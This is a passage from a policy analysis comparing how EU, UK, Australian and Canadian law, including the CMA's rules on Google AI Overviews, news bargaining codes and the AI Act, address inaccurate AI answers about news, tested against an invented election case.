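Suppose the invented election takes place in an EU country in 2027 and the voter used ChatGPT with search. The false answer about photo identification would not itself break the Act, but OpenAI would have to have considered wrong voting information in its risk assessment and taken effective steps to reduce that risk. The election guidelines warn against answers that misrepresent the pages they cite, as this one did, so OpenAI would find it hard to argue that the mistake was unforeseeable.

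The voter could complain to the national regulator, which would pass the complaint to its Irish counterpart or the Commission. In its first year, Germany's regulator acted on 1.3% of the complaints it received. The Commission can order urgent interim measures when users face serious damage, but only as part of proceedings against the company. It would be very unlikely to open proceedings and issue an order within a week. A call from election officials to OpenAI would probably achieve more. OpenAI would have reason to take the call seriously, because ignoring a known fault would look bad in any later investigation.

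The broadcaster could argue that false attributions harm media pluralism, and would ideally do so alongside other broadcasters and with collected examples. FIEG's complaint took more than six months to get from Rome to Brussels. The candidate whom the assistant calls a convicted fraudster would need to go to a national court, because the Act leaves it to other laws to define what is illegal and doesn't offer damages for a false accusation.

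If the voter had read the same words in an AI Overview, Google would have the same duties as OpenAI. The company would not have had to assess the risk if the words had come from Claude or Perplexity, because the Commission had designated neither by the end of August.

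## Competition authorities: control over content, attribution and ranking

Competition authorities restrain firms that customers and suppliers can't realistically avoid, and they don't normally consider whether news is true. In the UK, Google handles 90% of general search queries, according to Kennedys' *The UK digital markets regime in action*. Publishers can't realistically leave Google Search, even if they dislike how AI Overviews, Google's AI-generated search summaries, use their articles. The UK's competition authority, the CMA, therefore wrote rules for those summaries in 2026, and had to decide how far it could hold Google to account for their accuracy.

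### How the CMA got its power over Google

The Digital Markets, Competition and Consumers Act 2024 lets the CMA write binding rules, called conduct requirements, for a single firm. The CMA must first designate the firm as having strategic market status, meaning substantial and entrenched market power and a position of strategic significance in a particular digital activity. It designated Google in general search on 10 October 2025, for five years, and proposed several conduct requirements in January 2026. The CMA can fine a firm up to 10% of its worldwide turnover for breaking one.

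A designation covers only the specified activity of a firm. The CMA counts AI Overviews and AI Mode as part of general search, but not the Gemini assistant.

Under the Act, a conduct requirement must also serve fair dealing, open choices, or trust and transparency, and it must be one of the types the Act lists. The CMA must consider the likely benefits to consumers and show that the requirement is proportionate.

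Truthful news isn't one of these aims, though it can count as a benefit to consumers. In its January proposal, the CMA wrote that a well-functioning market would give people "a wide range of high-quality, accurate content". But it justified its attribution rule as a way to give publishers accurate information about how Google uses their work. A direct duty on Google to give true answers doesn't obviously fit any of the aims listed in the Act.

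### What publishers can now refuse

Publishers could already keep their pages out of AI Overviews, but the setting that did this also removed the short description under their links in ordinary search results. Google research published in 2019 found that showing less detail in this way cut visits to publishers by 45%. The news publishers that gave the CMA data got 37% of their online referrals from Google, more than from all other outside sources combined.

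The CMA's *Publisher CR Notice* of 3 June 2026 contains the binding text of the Publisher Conduct Requirement, the first conduct requirement the CMA imposed on any firm. Google must let publishers keep content collected by its search crawler (the program that fetches web pages for its search index) out of both the training and the grounding of its AI. Within search, publishers must be able to withhold single pages or sections of a site from grounding. Google may not punish publishers for withholding content by ranking them lower in ordinary results.

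The control has gaps. Under the CMA's *Interpretative Notes in relation to the Publisher Conduct Requirement*, Google doesn't have to remove content that its search AI models were already trained on. It may also use withheld content that it finds in open-source datasets, if the compilers obtained that content legally.

Many publishers wanted Google to run separate crawlers for search and for AI, so they could block the AI one. Google estimated this would cost more than £150 million a year, and the CMA decided better controls would work about as well for less money.

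Google must also tell publishers how often their content appears in its AI features and how many people click on it. Publishers asked for separate figures for AI Overviews and AI Mode, but Google said the two were becoming a single experience, and the CMA required only combined figures.

The duties don't all cover the same products:

| Duty | AI Overviews and AI Mode | Gemini assistant | Other companies' assistants |
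| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Let publishers withhold content | Yes | Yes | No |
| Give publishers figures on views and clicks | Yes | No | No |
| Attribute content clearly and accurately | Yes | No | No |
| Explain how the company checks facts | Yes | No | No |

The opt-out extends to Gemini because it concerns pages that Google collects through its dominant search engine, wherever Google then uses them.

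### Accurate attribution

The CMA first proposed that Google should attribute content "sufficiently" and credit sources that contributed significantly to an answer. Many publishers wanted a stricter rule, such as prominent attribution or a minimum standard. Google argued that no rule was needed, because it already had good reason to credit its sources and the new opt-out would give it more. It also said that nobody could easily determine which sources had contributed significantly, and that it might have to list dozens of irrelevant or unreliable ones.

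The CMA kept the duty but dropped the test of significant contribution. Google must now take "reasonable steps" to attribute content clearly and accurately and to give users a clear way to reach it. In doing so, it should consider users' experience, design and the diversity of sources. These qualifications give Google a lot of room to argue that a small or missing credit was a reasonable design choice. In January the CMA said it expected to consult Ofcom, which has duties on media plurality, about how Google had balanced these considerations.

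Google must also explain how it chooses which sources to credit, how it monitors the credits' accuracy, and how publishers can identify wrong ones.

This is the most specific legal duty on attribution in any regime considered so far, but it doesn't cover Gemini, which had by far the most sourcing problems in the EBU study.

### Why the CMA dropped the accuracy figures

The January proposal also included factuality metrics, which measure how accurate Google's AI answers are. Google objected that it already had an incentive to be accurate, and that the metrics would give rivals sensitive information, including in markets where it isn't dominant. It also said that publishers couldn't act on the metrics, and that they would mainly help people trying to manipulate its systems.

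Many publishers wanted Google to disclose more about attribution, and a few respondents said the attribution was sometimes inaccurate. The Open Data Institute, a British nonprofit, asked for an explanation of how Google monitors this.

The CMA removed the metrics from the final version, partly because it reasoned that AI answers are "inherently probabilistic" (a model may answer the same question differently each time) and so can't always be completely accurate. This is a good argument against demanding perfect answers but a weak one against publishing an error rate, which is the natural way to describe a product that fails unpredictably.

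The CMA was also concerned that only Google would have to publish figures. Users couldn't compare them with those of other services, and might leave Google for an assistant that made more mistakes but whose provider didn't report them. This is a serious objection for a competition authority. It suggests that every large provider should publish figures, which the CMA can't require under this designation.

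Finally, the CMA had seen no evidence that Google's answers were less factual than those of comparable services. That was a fair reading of the research, but there was very little research on AI Overviews, and the missing figures would themselves have been evidence. The test by NPR and NewsGuard in which AI search summaries did worse than chatbots came two months after the decision.

Cost probably wasn't decisive, since Google had estimated that the transparency and attribution parts of the January proposal would cost it up to £3.5 million a year.

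The remaining duty requires Google to publish an explanation of the steps it takes to "ensure and measure" factuality, including what it does about errors. Google could comply by describing its tests without giving the results. It may also leave out commercial information whose disclosure might significantly harm its legitimate interests, though it must tell the CMA what it has left out and why. The CMA already knows that human raters check how well sample AI Overviews match their sources. It can use its formal powers to ask Google for more evidence, so officials may eventually see error rates that the public does not.

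This requirement, part of a procedural duty, obliges Google to explain how it looks for errors but not to make them less frequent.

### No special procedure for complaints

Publishers told the CMA that they had no good way to get a wrong answer corrected. Iconic Media, a local news publisher, said it couldn't check AI answers by hand at scale. It wanted alerts showing where its content appeared, tools for flagging errors and a rapid correction process.

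Google pointed to the thumbs-up and thumbs-down buttons below its AI answers, which collect hundreds of thousands of ratings a day worldwide. The CMA accepted that these have limits, since publishers can't see the data and Google doesn't have to reply. The CMA still refused to require a special complaints procedure, because complaints could come from a large share of the billions of websites in Google's index and would concern answers that Google might not be able to reproduce.

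These difficulties don't rule out a smaller scheme. The CMA could have accepted complaints only from news publishers, or only about answers on elections and health, where errors do the most damage.

It relied instead on the opt-out, saying that a publisher worried about misattribution can withdraw the affected page. But if an AI Overview misreports a correct article, withdrawing the article removes the correct source and may leave the error in place. Google itself told the CMA, probably correctly, that page-level withdrawals might not fix systematic problems with factuality.

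### What Google did before the deadline

Google had until 3 December 2026 to comply with most of the requirement, and has until March 2027 to offer control over individual pages. Stan (2026) reports in *UK forces Google to offer AI search opt-out for publishers* that Google was already testing the opt-out with some British sites in June and planned to extend it worldwide.

PPC Land's *Google reacts to UK order with a Search Console AI opt-out toggle* describes a switch in Search Console, Google's tool for managing how a website appears in its search results. A site that opts out disappears from AI Overviews, AI Mode and the AI features in Google's Discover feed, and gets no visits from them. A publisher could not use the switch to withdraw a single article. Google says it doesn't use the choice to rank ordinary results. It also planned a dashboard showing which pages appear in its AI features,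 according to SiliconANGLE (2026).

In August, the CMA's *The publisher conduct requirement* said Google was "already rolling out parts of the control" and some of the new information for publishers. It reported no such progress on attribution or on the explanation of factuality, the two parts that matter most for accuracy.

That summary came four months before the deadline, so it doesn't show whether Google complied on time. The CMA will judge this partly from Google's own reports, which are due every six months in the first year. The CMA's *Publisher CR Compliance Reporting Notice* requires Google to describe how it assessed its own compliance. The January proposal included an independent audit at the start, with tests of whether withheld content stayed out of AI answers, but the CMA dropped the audit as unnecessary. It can still commission an outside report if it has doubts.

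### Whether opt-outs make answers worse

A publisher that withdraws its journalism protects its business, but may leave Google's AI with poorer material. The CMA recognised in January that this could lower the quality of answers and make people trust them less. It thought the risk was small because Google could usually find a substitute in its large index, and could pay important publishers to stay.

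The Stanford test supports this for widely reported stories, since one model answered most questions about BBC stories correctly without ever citing the BBC. National election rules are also easy to find elsewhere because official bodies publish them.

Another source is much harder to find for a local council decision or an investigation that only one newspaper has published. The search may then return nothing useful, or a page about something similar. These were the two most common causes of wrong answers in the Stanford test.

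Publishers that spend heavily on reporting are the most likely to opt out, because they have the most to gain from withholding their work. Propaganda sites have no reason to opt out, since they want as many readers as possible. If many good publishers left, the remaining pages would be less reliable on average. In IPPR's test, AI Overviews relied heavily on the BBC, so losing even one large publisher could affect the answers.

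It's unclear how many publishers will opt out. Some told the CMA that AI Overviews are now so prominent that they can't risk disappearing from them. Fewer publishers have used Google's existing AI opt-out, which covers products outside search, than have blocked OpenAI's crawler. A few said this was because they weren't sure how Google's control worked. The CMA expects even a rarely used opt-out to put pressure on Google to attribute content well. It may, but if publishers rarely opt out over inaccurate answers, Google will face little pressure to improve accuracy.

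The CMA plans to monitor visits to publishers, licensing deals, the number of links in AI answers and the use of the controls. It should also check whether answers get worse on subjects where many publishers have opted out. Google has the data to measure this, but outsiders would struggle to.

### Fair ranking inside AI Overviews

The CMA imposed a second requirement on 17 June, effective 17 December 2026. The *Fair ranking CR notice* requires Google to rank unpaid search results, including links inside AI Overviews and AI Mode, by objective and non-discriminatory criteria. Google may not favour a publisher because it advertises with Google or has another commercial deal with it, and may not rank a publisher lower for opting out of AI features.

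Licensing agreements may influence which outlets AI answers rely on, as ChatGPT's heavy use of the Guardian suggests. From 17 December, Google can't let such an agreement affect how it ranks links, but the rule doesn't apply to OpenAI.

The requirement also covers where Google puts ordinary links relative to its AI features, which was the main issue in Germany's case against AI Overviews. The CMA's *Interpretative Notes in relation to the Fair Ranking Conduct Requirement* give relevance, quality and the user's context as examples of acceptable criteria. Google may therefore have to justify putting an AI summary above the links by showing that it serves users better. Google can experiment with the position of a new feature for up to six months before the duty to treat its own and other companies' products alike applies.

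Quality is the criterion closest to accuracy. On a plain reading, Google could rank an electoral authority above a gossip site if it judged every site by the same standard. A few companies and groups asked the CMA to tie "objective" to standards outsiders could verify. In its *Fair Ranking Conduct Requirement* (2026), the CMA replied that the word's ordinary meaning was clear enough, so Google still decides how to measure quality.

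Google must give publishers 30 business days' notice of ranking changes that they can respond to. If at least 50 publishers send feedback about a change's effects within 30 business days after it takes effect, Google must pass that feedback to the CMA. A broadcaster couldn't use this procedure if an AI Overview misrepresented its correct report, because its complaint would concern the text of the answer rather than a change to the ranking.

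### The European Commission's antitrust case

The European Commission opened its own competition case against Google in December 2025. *From Crisis to Renewal* (2026), a policy brief by the European technology policy think tank Interface, written with researchers from IPPR, explains that the Commission is examining whether Google broke EU law by using publishers' content in AI Overviews without consent, payment or a way to opt out. The case is based on Article 102 of the Treaty on the Functioning of the European Union, which prohibits dominant firms from abusing their position.

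The EU also has a newer law for powerful technology firms, the Digital Markets Act. Unlike the British Act, it gives every designated firm the same fixed list of duties, which legislators wrote before AI Overviews existed. Interface thinks this made the EU law too inflexible to deal with AI Overviews quickly, so the Commission used traditional competition law instead. Cases under traditional competition law can take up to five years.

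In February 2026 the European Publishers Council (2026), which represents large media companies, filed its own formal complaint. The complaint describes Google as a business partner that publishers can't avoid and that takes their journalism without payment and uses it to replace them. It cites studies estimating that visits fell by more than 30% for the affected searches, and evidence that fewer than 5% of queries in interfaces like AI Mode lead to a click on another website.

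The Council wants publishers to have control over AI uses of their content, information about those uses, and fair payment, which governments in some other countries have pursued through bargaining codes. None of the three remedies it proposes addresses wrong answers. The Council raises accuracy only as a long-term worry, that AI services will become less reliable if the reporting they depend on disappears. The Commission could therefore win the case without requiring Google to correct any false statements.

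### The case for putting competition policy first

Interface recommends a "competition-first" approach in both the UK and the EU, supported by digital regulation. It calls for rules on fair ranking, attribution and the unauthorised use of content, and possibly compulsory payment. It argues that competition law is the fastest way to bind Google, the firm that matters most, and that the British system can adapt its rules to a particular product.

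This argument has held up well for Britain. The CMA took less than 14 months from designating Google to bringing its first requirement into force, and it wrote rules specifically about AI Overviews. The Commission took two years from designating Temu under the Digital Services Act to fining it. But the CMA's speed comes from the design of the 2024 Act rather than from competition law in general, as the Commission's slow antitrust cases show. Interface acknowledges that the EU has been slower, and values the EU's investigation mainly because it could settle whether Google must pay publishers.

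The approach is weaker on accuracy. Interface proposes judging success partly by whether error rates fall in AI Overviews and other AI summaries. Two months later, the CMA dropped the figures that could have shown whether Google's error rates were falling. Its reasons followed from its role as a competition authority, so others might well do the same.

Competition law also leaves out most of the market for AI assistants. Neither requirement applies to ChatGPT, for example. The CMA could write rules for OpenAI only after investigating the company and finding that it had strategic market status. Smaller assistants may never qualify, even if they are often wrong.

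More competition could in theory improve accuracy by itself, if users left services that made mistakes. *Google faces 12-slot UK search choice screen open to AI assistants* (Rijo, 2026) describes a CMA proposal from September that would make users of Google's Chrome browser choose a default search service, with AI assistants among the options. The CMA was still considering responses to the proposal in late October (CMA, *Google's general search services*, 2026).

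But users usually can't tell whether an assistant's answer is wrong, so they have little basis for choosing the more accurate service. Anyone who switched from Google Search to another company's assistant would also leave the only service in the UK with a binding duty to attribute news accurately. Few people may switch, however. KGI (2026), a research institute at Georgetown University, told the CMA that its proposals as a whole would change market shares marginally at most.

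Interface also questions the CMA's independence. Ministers removed its chair and have told it to support economic growth. Such pressure would be more dangerous if the CMA also had to judge the accuracy of political news.

The competition-first approach is therefore convincing for publishers' control over their work and for attribution by Google, but it does much less for readers who want accurate answers.

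### The test case under competition law

Suppose the false answer about photo identification appeared in an AI Overview in the UK after 3 December 2026. The link was right, but the attribution was arguably inaccurate because the answer credited the broadcaster with the opposite of what it had reported. One such answer wouldn't prove that Google had failed to take reasonable steps. If the broadcaster collected many examples, the CMA could ask Google how it checks its attributions and open an investigation, though not within the week before the election.

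The broadcaster could meanwhile press the thumbs-down button, write to the CMA or withdraw its content. Until Google offers control over single pages, the broadcaster might have to withdraw its whole site. Withdrawing even one page could do harm, because the AI Overview might keep giving the old rule but no longer link to the correct report.

In Germany, the broadcaster might also be able to argue that Google is a dominant firm that is obstructing its business by attributing false reports to it. Interface cites a Frankfurt court's view that false AI statements about a company can amount to anti-competitive obstruction.

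Both British requirements protect publishers, so they give no rights to the voter or the falsely accused candidate. The CMA has separate powers to act against businesses that mislead consumers, which might help the voter, but the candidate would still have to go to court. The broadcaster couldn't rely on the attribution duty if the answer came from ChatGPT or Gemini instead of an AI Overview.

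## News bargaining codes in Australia and Canada

Australia and Canada have laws that push platforms to negotiate payment with news publishers. Australia's News Media Bargaining Code of 2021 was the first such law in the world, according to PPC Land's *Australia’s news tax on Google and Meta*, and Canada's Online News Act followed in 2023. By contrast, the UK's competition rules let publishers withhold their work from Google's AI features but don't make Google pay for it.

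Legislators wrote both laws with links on search pages and social media in mind. They are relevant to AI answers mainly because supporters of licensing often claim that an assistant with paid access to good journalism will make fewer mistakes.

### How the Australian code worked

Parliament divided the work between two regulators and an elected minister. The media regulator, the Australian Communications and Media Authority (ACMA), decided which publishers qualified. The competition authority, the Australian Competition and Consumer Commission (ACCC), had proposed a code after a long inquiry into digital platforms. Its job was to advise and enforce. The Treasurer chose which platforms to bring under the code, or "designate".

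A publisher first had to register with ACMA. JWS's *Changes to Australia’s news media bargaining laws* (2026), a law firm's summary, lists content, Australian audience and professional standards tests, all of which still apply. To pass the standards test, a publisher must follow an outside code, such as the Australian Press Council's, or have comparable rules of its own. It must also be editorially independent of the people it covers.

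ACMA checks that a publisher has editorial rules, not whether its stories comply with them, so a newspaper that prints the wrong election date stays on the register. This lets the state favour careful journalism without ruling on what is true. Other ways of doing so are harder, and the government abandoned a bill on online misinformation in 2024. But the test applies to publishers, whose original reports are often correct, and there is no equivalent for the AI companies that retell those reports.

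Before designating a platform, the Treasurer had to consider whether it had much more bargaining power than Australian publishers, and whether its deals with them already contributed significantly to Australian news. A platform could therefore avoid designation by voluntarily signing enough deals.

A designated platform would have had to negotiate in good faith with registered publishers. If three months of talks and mediation produced no agreement on payment, the dispute could go to final-offer arbitration, in which each side submits one figure and a panel picks the one it finds more reasonable. The panel can adjust a figure only if both offers would seriously harm Australian news or consumers.

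Suppose a publisher asks for A$10 million, the platform offers A$4 million, and the panel thinks A$6 million would be fair. The platform's figure is closer, so the publisher gets A$4 million. If the publisher had asked for A$7 million, its figure would have been closer and it would have got A$7 million. An arbitrator who split the difference would reward exaggeration, because the publisher would get A$7 million by asking for A$10 million and A$9 million by asking for A$14 million. Final offers encourage both sides to name realistic figures, and often to settle without a panel.

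The arbitrators could decide only the payment. A publisher could ask during negotiations for a promise to correct misreported stories, but the arbitrators could not impose one if the platform refused. The code's closest provision to a rule on attribution required designated platforms to propose ways of recognising original reporting.

In practice, no Treasurer designated a platform, so no panel ever sat. The threat was enough to produce deals.

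### From a code to a levy

Rod Sims, who chaired the ACCC when Parliament passed the code, wrote in The Guardian that Google and Meta signed deals with virtually all publishers and have paid them around A$1 billion.

The code's weakness was that it applied only to platforms that carried news. In February 2021, before Parliament had passed the bill, Facebook blocked news in Australia for roughly a week, and lifted the block once the government agreed to amendments, according to News Media Coalition's *Australia leads in forcing big tech to help fund the news sector* (2026). When Meta's three-year deals expired, it refused to sign new ones. The Treasurer could have designated Meta under the code, but the company might have removed news again. The remaining deals were due to run out by mid-2026.

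The Australian government announced a new scheme, the News Bargaining Incentive, in December 2024. It is a tax that a company can avoid by paying publishers. Parliament passed it on 20 August 2026, and it came into force a week later, according to the Australian Taxation Office's page *News bargaining incentive*. The rate is 2.75% of a company's Australian digital advertising revenue, up from 2.25% in the original proposal.

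The tax applies to corporate groups with more than A$250 million of such revenue and either a social media service with over 5 million monthly users in Australia or a search service with over 10 million. In practice, it applies to Google, Meta, TikTok and LinkedIn (Stan, 2026, *Meta, Google, TikTok, and LinkedIn now face an Australian news law*). They owe it whether or not they carry news, so they can no longer avoid paying by removing news.

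Platforms can deduct 150% of their payments to large publishers from the tax, and 200% of their payments to small and medium-sized ones. A platform with A$2 billion in relevant advertising revenue would owe A$55 million, but could offset all of it by paying large publishers about A$37 million. It would need deals with at least eight news groups, and payments to any one group could offset no more than a quarter of the tax.

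If a company pays the tax instead, the government passes the money to publishers, mostly according to how many journalists they employ. Jobs that consist mainly of verifying news count towards a publisher's share, but the quality of that work does not affect it.

In *Australian parliament approves $215m tax on Big Tech to fund news*, Maguire (2026) expects the scheme to raise up to $215 million a year. The opposition senator Sarah Henderson said the 2021 deals had been worth at least $250 million, so publishers may receive less than before.

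### Whether the Incentive covers AI companies

Google's AI Overviews fall under the News Bargaining Incentive as part of Google Search, but separate AI assistants mostly do not. AdNews' *Last minute News Bargaining Incentive tweaks 'a meaningful improvement'* (2026) states that AI platforms "are not covered".

JWS and KPMG describe the law's exclusion for AI services differently. According to JWS, the law excludes a search service that solely or primarily uses large language models, but not one that only uses them to summarise or interpret results. Under that wording, the law seems not to cover ChatGPT, even when it searches the web. KPMG's *Australia* (2026) describes a narrower exclusion, for stand-alone services that generate answers "without conducting an underlying internet search", so the law might cover ChatGPT's search function. The difference may not matter yet, because an AI company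 that earns most of its revenue from subscriptions would probably fall below the advertising threshold.

It could matter more for Google. If Google keeps making its search engine more like an assistant, it may argue that the service "primarily" uses language models and that it therefore owes nothing. If that argument succeeded, the law would stop applying to Google just as more of its users were reading AI answers instead of news sites.

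A University of Sydney *Submission to the News Bargaining Incentive* recommended that the government consider whether to include major generative AI platforms in the scheme. In *News bargaining incentive* (December 2025), a committee of the Law Council of Australia called it "unnecessarily rigid" to define the scheme's scope by social media and search.

Technology companies object to the law for the opposite reason. *Australia’s Final News Bargaining Tax Revisions Fail to Address Fundamental Concerns* (2026), a paper from the industry lobby group CCIA, argues that a charge on platforms that carry no news has no meaningful connection to whether they benefit from news. That is true, but if the charge depended on carrying news, platforms could again avoid paying by removing it. CCIA also says the law breaks Australia's trade agreement with the United States and wants the US government to prepare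 a response.

### Canada's law and Meta's news ban

Canada's Online News Act follows the same steps as the Australian code, which are negotiation, mediation and final-offer arbitration. The CRTC, the country's broadcasting and telecoms regulator, administers the Act and decides which publishers qualify. To qualify, a publisher must have a code of ethics, so this test too covers a publisher's rules and not its individual stories.

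Under Canada's Online News Act, a platform can get an exemption by making acceptable agreements with publishers. Google got one by agreeing to pay C$100 million a year under a five-year deal that expires in 2029, according to MediaPolicy.ca's *Rumours of demise swirl for the Online News Act* (2026). An independent body, the Canadian Journalism Collective, distributes the money.

Meta chose to block news on Facebook and Instagram in Canada in 2023. Murray (2026) reports in *Canada and Meta are talking again, but Facebook’s news blackout remains* that the block was still in place in November 2026.

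The Media Ecosystem Observatory, a Canadian research group, studied the first year of the ban in *Old News, New Reality* (2024). Canadian news outlets lost about 85% of their engagement on Facebook and Instagram, and roughly 30% of local outlets that had been active on social media stopped posting there. Most Canadians didn't know about the ban. People kept using both platforms to follow politics, but without links to the reports that might have confirmed or corrected what they read. The study measured engagement, not what people knew, so it doesn't show that Canadians became worse informed, though local news readers probably had the fewest alternatives.

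The Act is still law, but its future now depends partly on trade talks with the United States. *Meta Pressures Canadian Government to Modify or Lift Online News Act* (Heer, 2026) quotes a Politico report in which Rachel Curran, Meta's public policy director in Canada, said a return of news by the end of 2026 was "very likely" to come through those talks. Politico later cited an anonymous official who said Ottawa had nearly agreed to such a deal. MediaPolicy.ca describes rumoured terms under which Meta would restore news, get an exemption without paying publishers under the Act, and start seeking licences to use Canadian news in its AI products.

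Paul Deegan, head of the publishers' association News Media Canada, doubts that the report is true. The union Unifor took it seriously enough to write to the minister in protest on 2 December (*Standing up for the Online News Act*, 2026).

Michael Geist, a law professor at the University of Ottawa, thinks the Canadian government has largely given up on making platforms pay. In *From Making Web Giants Pay to Paying Media Giants* (2026), he points to a budget with about C$1.5 billion of public money for culture and news. A parliamentary committee, however, has asked the government to uphold the Act and consider updating it for AI.

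| | Australia's 2021 code | Australia's Incentive | Canada's Online News Act |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Could a platform escape by removing news? | Yes | No | Yes |
| Does it cover separate AI assistants? | Only if the Treasurer designated one | Mostly no | Unclear |
| Must publishers have professional standards? | Yes | Yes, for deals that count against the tax | Yes |
| Does it set a standard for retelling news? | No | No | No |

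### Does paying for news make answers more accurate?

Licensing is likely to improve accuracy somewhat. A licence can give an assistant access to paywalled articles, and a direct feed can supply publishers' updates and corrections. Copilot's mistake about NATO came from a real but old news report, and an up-to-date feed might have prevented it.

So far, content agreements between publishers and AI companies do not appear to ensure that AI tools identify news articles correctly. In *AI Search Has A Citation Problem* (2025), Klaudia Jaźwińska and Aisvarya Chandrasekar of Columbia University's Tow Center gave eight AI search tools excerpts from 200 news articles and asked for each article's headline, publisher, date and web address. The tools answered more than 60% of the 1,600 queries incorrectly. ChatGPT identified only one of ten excerpts from the San Francisco Chronicle, although the newspaper's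 owner, Hearst, had a content agreement with OpenAI. Perplexity's free version identified all ten excerpts from National Geographic, which had no agreement with Perplexity and had tried to block its crawler.

The test measured how well assistants find sources, not how well they answer questions about the news, and it used a small sample of ten excerpts per publisher. The companies have also changed their products since early 2025. Still, the result suggests that a contract alone does not make an assistant handle a publisher's work properly.

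The EBU study supports the same conclusion. The assistants were allowed to read the broadcasters' pages during that test and still made frequent mistakes. A licensed feed is better than permission to crawl a website, but the assistants made many of the errors after finding the right page.

The most common cause of wrong answers in the Stanford test was a search that found nothing useful. Licences could still help with this if the missing page was behind a paywall or a block, and not just hard to find. They would do little when the model overrode what it had retrieved.

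Deals may have a clearer effect on which outlets people see. One sign is ChatGPT's heavy use of the Guardian, an OpenAI partner. Meta's AI partners include Reuters, Le Monde, Fox News and Newsmax, according to MediaPolicy.ca. Meta chose them itself, whereas under a bargaining code a body such as ACMA would at least check that the publishers had professional standards.

A proper test would compare an assistant's answers about a publisher's stories before and after a deal. Nobody appears to have published such a test, though an AI company could run one cheaply and a government could require it. Australia, for example, could count a deal against the tax only if the company reported how often its AI misrepresented that publisher's articles. This would turn the payment scheme into a modest process duty, though one that covered only publishers with deals.

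Extending a law like Canada's to AI assistants without such conditions could make their answers worse. A company might exclude publishers' pages to avoid paying for them, as Meta did with links. Facebook users can see that an article won't load, but an assistant's users may not notice that it has lost access to news sites, because it can still answer questions about the news from whatever is left, including propaganda and its old training text. The Australian approach is safer in this respect because a company saves nothing by dropping news.

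### The test case under a bargaining code

Suppose the voter in the invented case lives in a country with Australia's laws and reads the false answer about photo identification in an AI Overview. Google might have paid the broadcaster for its journalism, and the media regulator might have confirmed that the broadcaster has proper editorial standards. Neither would help the voter, because no one in the scheme is responsible for checking what Google's AI did with the report. If the answer came from ChatGPT, OpenAI probably wouldn't even have to pay the broadcaster.

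The broadcaster's best hope would be a private licensing deal that names someone at the AI company who must deal with errors quickly. A phone call to that person might get the answer fixed before polling day. None of the regulators considered so far could promise that. Large broadcasters could probably negotiate such a clause, but a small local paper might not be able to. The falsely accused candidate has no contract with the AI company and no rights under either country's law on news payments.

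If Canada's law applied to assistants, the company might have removed the broadcaster's pages to avoid paying for them. The voter could then have received the same wrong answer without the link to the correct report.

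## AI-specific laws and bodies

Laws written for AI cover the systems that write the answers, so they seem a more natural place for an accuracy rule than competition rules and payment schemes, which deal with what AI companies take from publishers. Article 15 of the EU's 2024 AI Act contains an accuracy rule, but it doesn't apply to ordinary answers about the news.

### Which systems must be accurate

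The AI Act puts its strictest rules on systems it classes as high-risk, such as software that screens job applicants. Article 15 requires these systems to achieve "an appropriate level of accuracy" and requires providers to declare that level, and the measure they used, in the instructions. This declaration is similar to the published error rate that the CMA decided not to require from Google.

The Act classifies systems as high-risk mainly by their intended purpose, and its list of high-risk purposes doesn't include answering questions about current events. The closest entry covers systems intended to influence an election or how people vote. A chatbot that a party builds to win over undecided voters would probably qualify. ChatGPT doesn't qualify, because OpenAI offers it for general use, even though it may mislead far more voters by accident.

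The Commission can add uses to the high-risk list within the areas the list already covers, which include democratic processes. It could try to add systems that answer questions about voting procedures. However, a general assistant isn't specifically intended for that use, and high-risk status would bring many other duties designed for more specialised products.

The accuracy rule isn't in force yet, either. Lawmakers amended the Act in July 2026 and postponed the high-risk rules, which had been due to apply from August (Cuatrecasas, *Digital Omnibus on AI has been published*).

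| Rule in the AI Act | Applies from |
| --- | --- |
| Tell users they are dealing with an AI system; label deepfakes and some public-interest text | 2 August 2026 |
| Mark AI output in machine-readable form | 2 August 2026 for new systems, 2 December 2026 for older ones |
| Accuracy of high-risk systems on the Act's list of uses | 2 December 2027 |
| Accuracy of high-risk systems built into regulated products | 2 August 2028 |

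### What the labels tell a reader

The first two rows of the table come from Article 50, which covers transparency. Lewis Silkin's *Council of the EU gives AI Omnibus final green light* (2026) describes the delay for older systems, which applies only to the machine-readable marks. Breaching Article 50 can cost a company €15 million or 3% of its worldwide turnover, whichever is higher, according to FEDIL, a Luxembourg business federation.

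Labeling text as AI-generated may make readers more careful, but correctly labeled text can still be false. People who ask ChatGPT about an election already know they are using AI.

One part of Article 50 concerns news. Anyone who publishes AI-generated text to inform the public about matters of public interest must disclose that AI generated it, unless a person has reviewed the text and someone takes editorial responsibility for it. This would apply to a website that posts an assistant's answers without reviewing them. It probably doesn't apply to an assistant's reply to a single user, which is hard to describe as published.

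### Systemic risk in the AI Act

Providers of the most capable general-purpose models (models that can do many kinds of task, like those behind ChatGPT and Gemini) must test them, assess and reduce systemic risks, and report serious incidents. The AI Office, part of the European Commission, supervises these providers. The Act presumes a model belongs in this group if training it took more than 10<sup>25</sup> computing operations.

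"Systemic risk" has a narrower meaning in the AI Act than in the Digital Services Act. The risk must be specific to a model's "high-impact capabilities" and able to spread harm on a large scale. The AI Act's preamble mentions harm to democratic processes and the spread of false content, so a company could reasonably include election errors in its assessment. But the code of practice that the Commission endorsed in 2025 lists only four risks that every signatory must assess: chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons; loss of control; cyberattacks; and harmful manipulation. Misreading a news report does not count as manipulation.

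A duty based on high capability is also poorly suited to mistakes about news. In the Stanford test, the small GPT-4o mini was the least accurate of the six models. Small models are less likely to cross the computing threshold, but companies may use them because they are cheap to run.

### When the model is inside a search engine

Google's AI Overviews and ChatGPT's search function come under both the AI Act and the Digital Services Act. The 2026 amendments are meant to prevent duplicate investigations under the two laws. The preamble to the European Parliament and Council's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) calls the risk assessment, mitigation and audits under the Digital Services Act the "first point of entry" for examining an AI system that is part of a designated search engine. The AI Office can still investigate breaches of the AI Act afterwards.

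The Commission therefore enforces both laws for these services. But under the preamble, it can use information obtained under one law to enforce the other only if the company agrees. If OpenAI's assessment under the Digital Services Act showed a high error rate on election questions, the AI Office would need OpenAI's consent to use it in a case under the AI Act. The Commission could presumably request the same information under the AI Act, but that would take time. The officials who enforce the Digital Services Act may also seek the AI Office's opinion on its own risk assessments, though it isn't clear how much of the underlying evidence they could then use.

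The amendments also make the AI Office the sole supervisor of most AI systems whose provider, or another company in the same group, developed the underlying model. These include assistants that the Commission hasn't designated as search engines, such as Anthropic's Claude. The AI Act therefore applies to companies that aren't subject to the strictest duties of the Digital Services Act, but supervision under it mostly involves checking their labels. An assistant that runs on another company's model generally stays under national supervision unless it is part of a designated service.

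### Germany's dispute over who enforces Article 50

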